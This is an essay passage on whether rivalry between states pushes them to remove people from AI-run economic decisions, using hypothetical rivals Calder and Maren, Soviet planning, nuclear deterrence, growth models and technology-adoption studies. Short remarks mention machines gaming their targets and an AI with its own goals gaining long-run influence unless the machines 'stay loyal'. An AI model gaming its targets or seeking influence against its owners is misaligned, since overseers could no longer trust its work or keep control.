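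Soviet planning failed partly because the calculations were too hard. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and mining a tonne of coal uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel in equipment. To deliver 100 tonnes of steel to builders, the country has to make about 105 tonnes of steel and 53 of coal, because the mines need steel too. Two such equations are easy to solve, but Soviet planners had to balance thousands of goods by hand, and a shortage of one could hold up many others. The Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote in the 1960s that a computer could solve the equations in under a second. That was optimistic at the time, but better computers would have solved much of this problem.

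If Soviet factories' reports were false, faster computers would only have turned them into plans sooner. A factory manager who could make 120 tractors had good reason to report that he could make only 100, because he would then meet his target easily and avoid a higher one next year. AI might do better, because cameras and meters could show what his machines were capable of. The planner could also replace him with software, which has no career to protect and so less reason to report false numbers. This is the best reason to think that AI planning could succeed where Soviet planning failed.

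Targets caused trouble even when the reports were honest. A steel mill that had to produce a certain number of tonnes could meet its target most easily by making its sheets too thick. Planners can add targets for thickness and quality, and AI could check many more of them than an inspector could. But someone still has to decide how much each target counts, and whoever has to meet the targets, human or machine, can exploit whatever they leave out. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) lists truthful reporting and the gaming of targets among the problems that AI planning would still face.

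Planned economies were also weak at developing new products. A factory that stopped its line to try something new risked missing its target, and no rival would take its customers if it never tried. Better computation can make experiments cheaper, but it gives a planner no reason to allow them.

Better computers would not have changed what the leaders wanted. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in a column for Diplomatic Courier, *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work* (2023), points to the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information and didn't miscalculate. Stalin used that information to take as much grain as he could, and a better computer would have helped him take more.

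The Soviet authorities refused to fund Glushkov's network, so nobody found out how much it would have achieved. Its budget was more than a trillion of today's dollars, though he promised it would earn back its cost several times over. Cosmos Institute suggests that even the Soviets had lost faith in planning by then, but the cost alone may explain the refusal. The Soviet Union shows how planning fails with poor computation and poor incentives, but not how it would do if machines fixed the computation and some of the incentives.

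The Soviet case also supports a reply to Hayek. Even if he was right about human planners, competition between states could still spread central planning by machines. Many people in the West wanted to copy the Soviet economy while it seemed to be doing well. If one country put its whole economy under a single AI and clearly prospered, others might find it hard not to do the same, especially if they feared its army.

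That reply assumes that the country would prosper, which is the point in dispute. Even if it did, countries that kept their markets might lose influence only slowly, as their share of the world's resources shrank. The West's interest in planning also shows the risk of copying another state's economy. People admired the Soviet economy for decades before its weaknesses became obvious, and a state that had copied it early would have copied those weaknesses too.

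### Helping people or replacing them

The argument from augmentation doesn't depend on any knowledge staying out of reach of machines. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) imagines that an inventor in ancient Greece had built machines that could do every job of the time. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, and clay pots, tunics and horse-drawn carts would have cost almost nothing. But machines would have treated the sick by bleeding them, and people would have lived much worse than they do now.

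Most of the value in a modern economy comes from goods that didn't exist in the past, and making them created new kinds of work. About 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Brynjolfsson therefore argues that machines that help people do new things create more value than machines that replace people in existing tasks. Amazon, for example, changed how people find and buy books rather than putting robot cashiers in bookshops.

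He also thinks that firms automate too much, for reasons other than the lost demand described in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Replacing a worker with a machine is easier than redesigning a business, and managers can measure the savings immediately. The tax system also encourages automation. When he wrote, the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. He makes no claim about rivalry between states. But if he is right, a government that removed these incentives could expect its economy to do better than one that kept them, and Maren's rush to replace people might be partly due to its tax code.

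In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan apply the argument to the design of AI. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but object to the belief that AI has to develop towards automating everything. They think research neglects other directions, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science.

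They propose several changes that would help people and machines work together:

- *Show the work.* Most AI systems hand over a finished result. "White-box agents" would also show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that a person could correct them along the way.
- *Answer quickly.* People lose their concentration if they have to wait twenty minutes for each reply. A faster agent would let them think alongside it.
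- *Allow steering throughout.* A person usually gives an agent a task, leaves and checks the result later. Unger and Narayanan want people to be able to guide the work continuously.

They note that a human "in the loop" may only wait at the start and the finish. This criticism applies to Calder's law as well as Maren's methods. An officer who sees a loan only when it needs her signature can add little, however good she is at her job. If she had worked on it with the machine from the beginning, she might have noticed the road closure before anyone drew up a contract. Calder would then gain more by changing how its officers work than by protecting their right to sign.

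### Whether augmentation lasts

The main objection is that augmentation may be a step towards replacement. The Greek example compares machines that do a fixed list of old jobs with people who keep inventing new ones for thousands of years. If machines can invent too, automating everything includes automating invention, and the comparison no longer favours people. Competition depends on how people working with machines compare with machines working alone. Brynjolfsson is surely right that people and machines together can do more than people alone, but that is a different comparison.

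A loan officer can go from making her bank money to losing it money even if she does her job equally well throughout. Suppose she costs the bank $60,000 a year in salary and delay. The bank's software lets through ten bad loans a year, each of which would lose $20,000, and she catches half. She saves $100,000, so the bank is $40,000 better off with her. A later version of the software lets through only four bad loans a year. She still catches half, but now she saves only $40,000, so the bank is $20,000 worse off with her.

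In chess, strong players working with computers could beat computers alone for some years, until the programs became too good for human advice to help. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it may be a poor guide to lending or investment. Experiments on people working with machines give mixed results in other kinds of work.

Augmenting workers can also speed up their replacement. White-box agents need step-by-step records of how lawyers, doctors and scientists work. Unger and Narayanan observe that companies are already rushing to collect such records, often to replace the people who produce them. A worker who corrects a machine is also teaching it to do the job without her. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig likewise describe AI learning the unwritten rules of a job by watching experts do it.

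The usual reply is that people will move to new tasks, as they have before. Jet engines made each pilot far more productive, and airlines hired more pilots because more people wanted to fly. Brynjolfsson himself warns that this pattern may not continue. It lasts only while new tasks for people appear faster than machines learn to do them. In 2018 he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. But that was before today's language models, and we can learn little from it about how fast machines are catching up.

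Economists sometimes add that, by the principle of comparative advantage, people would keep working even if machines were better at everything, because each machine would be busy with what it does best. This may keep people in work, though not necessarily at a good wage. It is a weaker reason to keep people in charge of decisions, because when a machine has to wait for a person's approval, the decision takes up the machine's time as well as the person's.

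### Spreading a technology among many users

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding connects people's skills to the rise and fall of states. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a state gets ahead by putting a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, to use across its whole economy, which can take decades. Many other writers assume that it gets ahead by dominating the newest industries. General-purpose technologies keep improving, have uses throughout the economy and require firms to change how they work.

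Suppose that AI raises a firm's output by 20%. Calder, a state with better laboratories than its rival Maren, invents it, but only a tenth of Calder's economy uses it, so national output rises by 2%. Maren copies it some years later and spreads it through 60% of its economy, so its output rises by 12%.

Ding tests the idea on three industrial revolutions. In the first, he attributes Britain's lead more to the spread of machinery across many trades, helped by a large supply of people with mechanical skills, than to its cotton mills. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely and trained many ordinary engineers to use them. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but the United States kept its lead as computers spread through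 its economy.

In each case the successful country's institutions gave the necessary skills to ordinary engineers, not just to a few brilliant inventors. If AI follows the same pattern, a state that neglects its people's education because it expects machines to do the work soon may find that too few of them can use the machines. Daniels and Chang similarly expect scientists and engineers to matter more.

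However, Ding's argument is about people who can use a technology, not people who approve decisions. An engineer who installs automatic lending software in fifty banks is both spreading AI and removing loan officers. Calder's law could even slow the spread that Ding thinks is decisive, if firms delay using AI because every decision needs a signature. Ding's evidence gives Calder a good reason to train engineers, but a much weaker reason to keep approvers.

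AI may also depend less on skilled users than earlier technologies did, because an AI system can explain how to use it and write the software that connects it to a firm's records. Goldfarb cites a survey in which 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024, which means it spread faster than personal computers or the internet. Still, asking a chatbot for help is much easier than reorganising a company around AI, and in Ding's cases reorganisation was the slow part. Until machines can handle that reorganisation too, countries with many capable people should have an advantage.

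### How long people have to add value

All three arguments make it plausible that people add value today, but the evidence that they always will is much weaker. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still do better with rare cases that have little data, and with cues picked up in person. But they expect this advantage to shrink as machines learn from fewer examples. Anyone who expects it to last has to explain why machines will stop improving before they match people at these tasks.

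The claim about today is enough to decide whether Maren should dismiss its loan officers this year, but the second answer needs something close to the stronger claim to show where competition leads in the end. Competition could penalise Maren for removing people too early and later penalise Calder for keeping them too long. Suppose people are worth keeping for another fifteen years, during which Calder grows at 3% a year and Maren at 2%. Calder's economy ends up about 16% larger. If machines then become better on their own, so that Maren grows at 4% and Calder, which still keeps its approvers, at 2%, Maren catches up in less than eight years.

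The weaker claim could still matter in the long run if early mistakes are hard to undo. Maren's banks might lose so much in those fifteen years that investors leave for good, or Calder might use its lead to get other states to accept rules that protect human roles. In either case, what happens later may matter less. Both are possible, but neither follows from the three arguments.

People's knowledge of what they want is the knowledge machines are least likely to acquire. Hayek thought that only individuals know how much their own aims matter to them, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow that machines may never learn human preferences perfectly. This gives even a highly automated state a reason to keep finding out what its citizens want. But it could learn this from what they buy and how they vote, without letting any of them make decisions such as whether to approve a loan.

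## The case that states remain free to choose

Suppose Calder keeps its approval law for fifty years and its economy shrinks to two-thirds the size of Maren's. If competition rewards removing people, Calder should by then have repealed the law or lost control of its own affairs. Defenders of the third answer doubt that either has to happen. They offer two arguments, either of which would be enough to leave Calder a choice. Some argue that rivals seldom destroy a state for being poorer, and others that keeping people involved costs too little to make a state much poorer.

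### How often states disappear

A practice can vanish through elimination only if the states that keep it lose their independence. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic study of how often that happens in *State Death in the International System* (2004). She counts a state as dead if another state conquers it or occupies it for a long time, if it joins a federation, or if it breaks up. According to Knowt's study notes on the paper, 50 of 202 states died between 1816 and 1992, 35 of them violently. Fazal's later book, *State Death*, says that nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. That share is higher because many of the 202 states arose later and had less time to die.

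The dates behind these numbers weaken the theory of elimination. Up to 1945, a state died violently about once every four years, but after 1945 such deaths almost stopped. States still disappeared, but mostly by agreement, as when the two Germanies united or Czechoslovakia split. *what's the difference?* (2022), a blog post that reproduces a Vox article on Fazal's work, gives North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 as a probable exception.

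Fazal also finds only a weak link between a state's power and its survival; location mattered more. The states most likely to die were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain an advantage, so each has a reason to seize it first. Poland in the eighteenth century is the classic example. Fazal credits the change after 1945 largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported and enforced. If she is right, Calder should worry less about its growth rate than about its neighbours and who enforces the norm.

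Her findings are limited for this purpose because her sample includes only states with at least half a million people and diplomatic recognition. This rule tends to leave out the African kingdoms that European empires took over in the nineteenth century, where the gap in wealth and weapons was greatest. Those kingdoms may be a better guide than the states in her sample to what happens if Maren becomes fifty times richer than Calder.

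The norm may also weaken. Fazal warned in *State Death* that violent state deaths could become common again if American power or preferences changed. In *The Return of Conquest?*, her article on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, she notes that no country had tried to conquer another recognised country outright since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. A norm that depends on a powerful enforcer gives Calder little protection if the fastest-growing state wants to break it.

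Finally, Fazal's counts don't cover states that formally survive but depend on a rival that owns their ports or holds their debt. The counts are therefore strong evidence against elimination by conquest, but weak evidence against elimination in a wider sense that includes such dependence.

### Nuclear weapons and smaller economies

Calder could also protect itself without relying on a norm, through nuclear deterrence: it could discourage attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), suggests that a coalition with only 5% of the world's output might still have considerable leverage over one with 95% if it had nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to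 devastate Seoul.

Calder would take a long time to fall that far behind. If the two states start out equal and Calder grows at 2% a year while Maren grows at 4%, Maren needs about 150 years to reach 95% of their combined output. Until then, and perhaps afterwards, Maren could lose its largest cities as a result of an invasion.

But deterrence depends on technology. Assadi points out that a state that learned to block nuclear missiles before anyone else might be able to conquer the rest. A larger economy makes such a discovery more likely and pays for more interceptors afterward. So Calder can't just build a hundred warheads and ignore growth. It has to make sure they can still get through Maren's defenses, which may become harder as Maren gets richer.

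A state could automate only what matters for defence, since most automation has no obvious military use. Calder could let machines run its weapons factories and air defences while people go on approving loans and stocking shops. But civilian industry can switch to making weapons. In the Second World War, Japan's large navy couldn't make up for America's advantage in car factories and oil fields. A country with a hundred million delivery drones would likewise be well placed to build military ones.

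Nuclear weapons also deter only some threats. If Maren outbid Calder for copper and Calder threatened nuclear war in response, nobody would believe the threat. Deterrence makes invasion unlikely, but it leaves Maren free to use its wealth in other ways.

### Fixed costs and growing costs

Calder needs much less protection if its economy stays close to Maren's in size. Whether it stays close depends on how the cost of human involvement changes as the economy grows.

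Suppose that two states, Maren and Calder, each start with 100 units of capital and earn 20% a year on it. That is far faster than any economy grows today, but it makes the effect easy to see. Maren reinvests everything. Calder spends one unit in the first year on keeping people involved and reinvests the rest, so after a year it has 119 units to Maren's 120. How the gap changes after that depends on what Calder spends in later years.

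If the cost is fixed at one unit a year, Calder's capital after *t* years is

5 + 95 × 1.2^*t*,

while Maren's is 100 × 1.2^*t*. Calder settles at 95% of Maren's size and stays there. The reason is that 5 units of capital, earning 20%, produce one unit a year forever. Calder has in effect put 5 units into a fund that pays for human involvement and let the other 95 grow exactly as fast as Maren's.

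If Calder instead spends 5% of its output every year, it also spends one unit in the first year. But the bill grows with the economy, and Calder's capital grows at 19% instead of 20%. The difference compounds:

| Years | Calder's capital as a share of Maren's, fixed cost | The same, if Calder spends 5% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 96% | 92% |
| 50 | 95% | 66% |
| 100 | 95% | 43% |

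Much of the disagreement about competition is therefore about whether the cost is fixed or grows with the economy. People who expect Calder to keep its freedom tend to imagine something like a fixed cost, while those who expect it to give in tend to imagine a cost proportional to the size of the economy.

Calder is safe even if the cost grows, as long as it grows more slowly than the economy. If the cost starts at one unit and rises by 10% a year, Calder settles at 90% of Maren's size.

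The growing cost is also easier to bear when the economy grows more slowly. If both states earned 2% a year instead of 20%, spending 5% of output would cut Calder's growth only to 1.9%, and after fifty years its economy would still be about 95% as large as Maren's. At growth rates close to today's, a state can afford considerable human involvement for a very long time.

How Maren spends its money also matters, because no real state reinvests everything. If Maren's rulers spend 5% of output on palaces, Calder can spend 5% on its citizens and keep up. Only spending beyond what its rivals waste puts Calder at a disadvantage.

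### Which kinds of involvement stay cheap

"Keeping people involved" covers incomes, votes and approvals, and their costs behave differently.

The burden of supporting citizens' **incomes** depends on what the state promises. Suppose Calder promises every citizen a home, food and medical care at today's standard. If the population stays the same, so does the cost, even after fifty years of 20% annual growth have made the economy about 9,100 times larger. A guarantee that starts at one unit and rises by 2% a year would leave Calder at about 94% of Maren's size. But if Calder promises its citizens 5% of national income, the cost will stay at 5% of income forever. Citizens may well insist on a share, because people tend to judge their incomes by what others have, but that would be their choice, and they could change it if Maren began to look dangerous.

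The cost of holding an election is mostly fixed, because a country needs about the same number of polling stations however rich it is. Voters' choices may be expensive, though, and a public that votes to consume half of output will slow its economy down. Waiting four years for the next election does little harm when an economy changes slowly, but it can do more harm when the economy doubles in size every year and is sixteen times larger by the next vote. A parliament that can meet at short notice would solve part of this problem.

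**Approval of each decision** is the kind that puts a heavy burden on the economy. The number of decisions grows roughly with the economy. If Calder starts with 10,000 approvers and its economy grows 9,100-fold, it will need about 91 million approvers to read files as carefully as before. It may run out of people, and then it has to let files wait or let officers sign without reading. The speed-up formula shows that the wait matters more as machines get faster, so the damage can grow even faster than the economy.

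Requiring human approval only for large decisions keeps the cost of approval down in the long run only if the law limits the number of those decisions. Each year, more investments will exceed a fixed threshold such as $10 million. A law that instead covers the thousand largest decisions each year would keep the workload the same. People would then approve a shrinking share of all decisions, but they could still stop those that do the most to shape the country.

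So the argument from low cost works well for elections, a modest guaranteed income and human review of a limited number of decisions, but badly for Calder's actual law.

### Competing now and choosing later

A state might avoid even a small disadvantage by postponing what it cares about. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman, who in 2012 applied it to two civilisations spreading through space. One cares only about expanding as fast as it can, while the other wants to fill space with people who lead rich, happy lives. The second might lose if it spends resources on happiness that its rival spends on spaceships, but it might avoid this by expanding first and spending on happiness later.

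Shulman thought a civilisation that wanted to create happiness would lose almost nothing to a rival. It could expand at nearly full speed until it reached the last galaxies within range, and only then start making anyone happy. Until then, its probes would only need to carry some extra instructions, which he guessed might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind its rival.

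The argument needs several conditions:

- *The race has to end.* The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach. If space went on forever, even a handicap of one part in a trillion would eventually decide the outcome.
- *The goal has to survive.* Computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so a digital goal could last much longer than an inherited trait does in animals.
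- *The winners have to be able to relax.* If they must spend everything they have on defending their territory, the happy lives never begin.

Competition between states doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions. It has no definite end, so if Calder removed its approvers until the danger had passed, it might never bring them back. Calder's goal would also have to survive in people and institutions, which change more easily than error-corrected code. A generation that had never approved a loan might not know how to do it or see why anyone would want to.

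In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument about AI. He assumes that if an AI with its own goals could use a strategy to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a similar one. The group would end up with about as much influence as the AI and could decide later what to do with it. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a plan that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that plan herself.

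Applied to states, the idea is that Calder can copy whatever makes Maren successful. If Maren's machines find an excellent way to invest, so can Calder's, and Calder's citizens can decide what to do with the profits. For this to work, Calder needs AI that is as capable as Maren's and actually serves its citizens, and the citizens must not give away or waste their resources.

One objection is that an AI that carries out its owner's mistaken instructions will lose to one that doesn't. If Calder's citizens insist on a foolish investment, their AI has to make it. Christiano has broader instructions in mind, such as making money while keeping the owner in control of the company and its profits. Such instructions avoid many mistakes, but they do so by taking people out of the individual decisions.

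The assumption can also fail when both sides can lose. Suppose Calder and Maren have identical weapons. Whoever attacks has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both countries, and if neither attacks, each has an even chance of coming out on top. Calder's citizens value their own victory at 3, Maren's victory at 2 and ruin at 0. Maren's rulers value their own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. Calder can attack, wait or give in, and if it waits, Maren gets the same options:

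- If Calder waits, Maren attacks, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. Calder can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
- If Calder attacks, it can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
- If Calder gives in, it gets 2.

Calder's best choice is to give in, even though it could have copied anything Maren did. It loses because its citizens care about avoiding ruin and Maren's rulers don't. A state that looks after its people may have this weakness even if looking after them doesn't slow its growth.

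Shulman and Christiano both argue that people could still decide what an economy is ultimately for, but neither defends keeping people in its day-to-day decisions. Both arguments are consistent with a national fund that machines run entirely, without human approval, to grow as fast as possible while citizens decide how to spend the proceeds. The arguments give good reason to think that citizens could keep their influence after they stop making most decisions, provided that the machines stay loyal.

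### When competition overrides choice

Assadi studies the conditions under which people would lose even that ability. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Like Dafoe, he uses the example of farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over land with hunter-gatherers, who had to move, die or take up farming.

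He accepts that competition looks much weaker today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer and they could probably produce more if they relaxed the rules. Their economies haven't collapsed, and their rivals haven't conquered them. Calder's approval law could survive in the same way.

But Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, people in most countries can afford costly choices because they now live far above subsistence. If a given stock of resources can produce only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could then use up the surplus. Second, technology now changes so quickly that competition has little time to weed out practices that don't suit it. If progress slows, competition may have more time to eliminate inefficient practices.

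In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi describes the present as what the economist Robin Hanson calls a "dreamtime". Most people today can be wrong about many things and still eat, unlike a subsistence fisherman, who can't stay wrong for long about where the fish are. Assadi adds that digital minds, if they ever exist, could end the dreamtime quickly, because copying a program is much easier than raising a child. All of this is speculative, and some of it concerns the very distant future.

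Assadi thinks any of three conditions could, in principle, stop competition from deciding the outcome. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. States could agree among themselves not to use them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each state could ignore the others. The people of the Andaman Islands kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years after farming spread elsewhere, because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

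If competition always wins when all three are missing, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

With invented values of 80%, 70% and 60%, the result is about 34%. Assadi doesn't recommend any particular values. He wants to show that anyone who dismisses the possibility has to be very confident that at least one of the three will hold.

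The calculation depends on the assumption that competition always eliminates a costly practice when the three conditions are missing, and the fixed-cost example is a reason to doubt it. In that example, Calder has no world government above it, no agreement with Maren and no special advantage in defence, but it still ends up 95% as large as its rival. A practice that costs little can survive ordinary competition for a very long time. Assadi's conditions matter most for practices whose costs keep growing, such as approval of every decision.

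### Dominance without conquest

The best reply to the third answer is that Maren might not need to conquer anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking its rivals or breaking any international norm. Neither Fazal's norm nor a nuclear arsenal would obviously stop such growth.

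At ordinary growth rates this takes a very long time. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output never change. If one grows faster, the number of years it needs is roughly

ln(*m*)/*g*,

where *g* is the gap in growth rates and *m* is the number of times its output has to multiply relative to everyone else's. A country with a quarter of world output, about the American share today, has one-third as much as all the others combined. To produce 90% of the total it needs nine times as much as they do, so *m* is 27.

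| Gap in annual growth | Years to reach 50% of world output | Years to reach 90% | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 110 | 330 | 570 |
| 2 percentage points | 55 | 165 | 285 |
| 10 percentage points | 11 | 33 | 57 |

If capital earns 20%, Calder's 5% spending would give Maren a lead of one percentage point, which Maren would have to keep for centuries. If capital earns 2%, the lead would be only a tenth of a point, and Maren would have to keep it ten times as long.

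Davidson thinks AI could change this by making growth speed up. If machines can do all the work, a country can turn output into more machines, which produce more output, and its growth rate rises as its economy gets larger. Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth that much, but if it did, small differences would matter far more. In his simplest model, which leaves out trade and copying, each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so larger economies grow faster.

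Suppose Maren starts at 100 and initially grows at 2%, while Calder starts at 95 after a fixed cost and pays nothing further for human involvement. Calder still falls to 79% of Maren's size after 40 years. It falls to 53% after 47 years, when Maren is growing fast enough to double in about two years, and to 28% two years later. The model can describe only part of any real history because its output becomes infinite in year 50. Still, it shows that a small, one-off cost that is safe under steady growth may be ruinous if growth keeps accelerating.

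Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the others. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so if Maren had a quarter of world output, the countries with the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world, and he thinks a country could reach that share. By his figures, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

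A bloc that large would still depend on others at first. No country can make advanced chips alone, for instance, and cutting off trade suddenly might reduce everyone's output to a third. The leader could instead separate gradually, or accept the loss because it expected to recover quickly.

Davidson finds one objection most convincing: countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries instead of making their own, which helps explain why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. To outgrow the world, the leader would have to stop its companies from selling their best products abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. He thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by an alliance against authoritarian rivals or by a small group that had seized power, and he is unsure whether it would succeed.

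A reader who commented on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong expects copying to become much harder, because once AI systems do the research, no human employee will know the secrets and no human spy can join the team. If that is right, removing people would give Maren an advantage unrelated to speed or wages, since every approver in Calder who reads the file on a new technology could leak it. The reader also assumes that other countries neither attack the leader nor impose a very strict embargo on it, and Davidson likewise leaves military intervention out of his analysis. But a nuclear-armed Calder that could see Maren heading for 90% of world output would have a strong reason to threaten military intervention while it still could.

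Even if Davidson is right, the leader in his scenario gets ahead by having better AI and keeping it from others. Calder's law doesn't prevent Calder from developing AI as good as Maren's. The law itself would cause Calder to lose its independence in this way only if approvals slowed its growth by several percentage points for decades, or put it slightly behind just as growth began to accelerate.

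## Whether rivalry between states speeds the adoption of machines

The best evidence that governments adopt new machines faster when they face strong rivals comes from Milner, a political scientist, and Solstad, a data journalist. They compared how fast countries adopted new technology over almost two centuries with how evenly power was spread among states at the time.

### Why evenly matched rivals might matter

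Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and a government can slow its arrival with import restrictions, monopolies or strict safety rules. Established firms often lobby for such barriers, and workers who fear for their jobs may support them. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate that lobbying accounts for half of the variation in how technologies spread. When a country adopts new technology despite this opposition, they think the reason is often the prospect of a dispute with another state.

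In the model, a new technology makes a country stronger, and the government decides how much to support the technology. The country may later quarrel with a rival, which could be weak or strong. If one side is clearly stronger, the other backs down, but if they are closely matched, both escalate and either could lose. Becoming slightly stronger therefore matters only against rivals of similar strength.

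Suppose the strengths of Calder's possible rivals range evenly from −10 to 10. If Calder moves up by one point, it overtakes 5% of them. If they range only from −5 to 5, the same step overtakes 10%, so the same railway or power station does twice as much for Calder's security. Firms that dislike the new technology also want the country to be safe, so they have less reason to fight it when it adds more to security. Milner and Solstad therefore expect governments everywhere to let in new machines faster when power is spread more evenly among states.

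### Twenty technologies over two centuries

To test this, they needed a measure of how unevenly states share power. They took each state's average share of the world's total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If *s* is that share and *n* is the number of states, the concentration of power is

√[(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)].

It is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. With one leader and four equal followers, it is 0.28 when the leader has about 42% of the total and 0.24 when the leader has about 39%.

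The study measured adoption as the yearly growth in units per person of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors, electricity and television sets, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. It stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most. Otherwise, a country that sent fewer telegrams because it had telephones would have appeared to be falling behind.

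The main regression has 82,567 observations, each for one technology in one country in one year. The coefficient on concentration is −0.336, so adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. A fall in concentration of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, is associated with adoption growing by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, a difference of about 1.3 percentage points (0.336 × 0.04). After twenty years at the faster rate, a country would have about three times as many machines per person, instead of 2.3 times as many. This is a large response to a small change, since the leader's share in the five-state world would only have to fall from 42% to 39% to produce it.

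The number of observations makes the result look more certain than it is. Every country has the same value for concentration in a given year, so the study covers fewer than 200 distinct values, and those from neighbouring years are similar. Milner and Solstad therefore also averaged all countries and technologies into one series of 188 years. In that series, concentration alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in how fast the world adopted technology. When they controlled for the world's average level of democracy, the estimated effect of concentration shrank by more than a third but remained clear.

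They then used a Granger test to check which came first. The test shows whether the past of one series helps to predict a second series better than the second's own past does alone. Past changes in concentration helped to predict adoption, but past adoption didn't help to predict concentration. This makes it less likely that new machines were changing the balance of power rather than the reverse. As Milner and Solstad say, it doesn't prove that concentration caused adoption, because one thing can help to predict another without causing it.

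A third factor could have driven both the concentration of power among states and the pace at which they adopted technology. For example, concentration jumped after major wars, when many countries were also too damaged to buy much. The result held when Milner and Solstad controlled for the five years after each world war, the Cold War and military spending. It also held when they left steel and energy out of their measure of power because both depend on technology.

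Two other checks test more directly whether states were responding to rivals. The effect grew by about 20% when Milner and Solstad excluded televisions and cash machines, which are little use in a confrontation. Countries also responded more strongly to their neighbours' adoption when power was less concentrated, as they would if they copied rivals for fear of falling behind.

Countries also adopted machines faster as they became more democratic. On a scale from −10 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic), each step up is associated with adoption growth about 0.1 percentage points higher, so moving from full autocracy to full democracy would add roughly two points. This is evidence against a general rule that a state must exclude its citizens from government to modernise. The pattern could still be different for machines that make decisions than for telephones and tractors.

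### Sweden's railways

By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years. An earlier canal had cost a great deal and made no profit. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera, and large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position. In the 1840s Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen twice obtained royal permission to build railways with private money, but failed both times.

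The Crimean War broke out in October 1853 and soon set Russia against the Ottoman Empire, Britain and France. Sweden's parliament met the following month and before long approved large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared them to fortifications. Sweden built its first lines in the second half of the 1850s, and by the early 1870s railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

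Swedish politicians had known for years that railways could carry troops, but the war made defence urgent. This fits Milner and Solstad's account well because the politicians themselves gave defence as their reason. However, anyone who wanted railways for other reasons would also have talked about defence in wartime.

The case fits the statistics less well. The concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. According to the main regression, a fall of that size would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year, too little to explain such a sudden change of policy. Parliament seems to have reacted to a war, not to the gradual shift in power that the regression measures. If governments generally behave like this, Calder might ignore Maren's growth for decades and then repeal its own approval law within months of a crisis.

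A threat from abroad also helped to move decisions from many people to a few, though not to machines. Nils Ericson, a colonel in the navy's engineering corps, received what one account calls "authoritarian powers" to plan the lines and direct their construction.

### Buying a machine and letting it decide

Milner and Solstad counted physical machines and left out management practices, so their results don't show who made decisions. Most of these machines needed people to run them. Tractors replaced farmhands, but farmers still chose what to sow, and trains needed drivers and people to set the fares.

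The cash machine is one of the few exceptions, since it checks an account and pays out money without a clerk's approval. If rivalry had pushed states to hand over decisions, cash machines might have spread faster when power was less concentrated. Yet the overall result became stronger when Milner and Solstad dropped cash machines and televisions from the analysis. This is only a hint, because the two were dropped together and paying out a customer's own money is a very simple decision.

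The study provides good evidence that rivalry makes governments more eager for useful machines, but almost no evidence that it makes them remove people from decisions.

Milner and Solstad class the Cold War, a contest between two superpowers, as a period of high concentration, in which most countries had less to gain by catching up. If the United States and China pull far ahead of the rest with AI, the same reasoning suggests that the average country will feel less pressure, although the two leaders may feel more.

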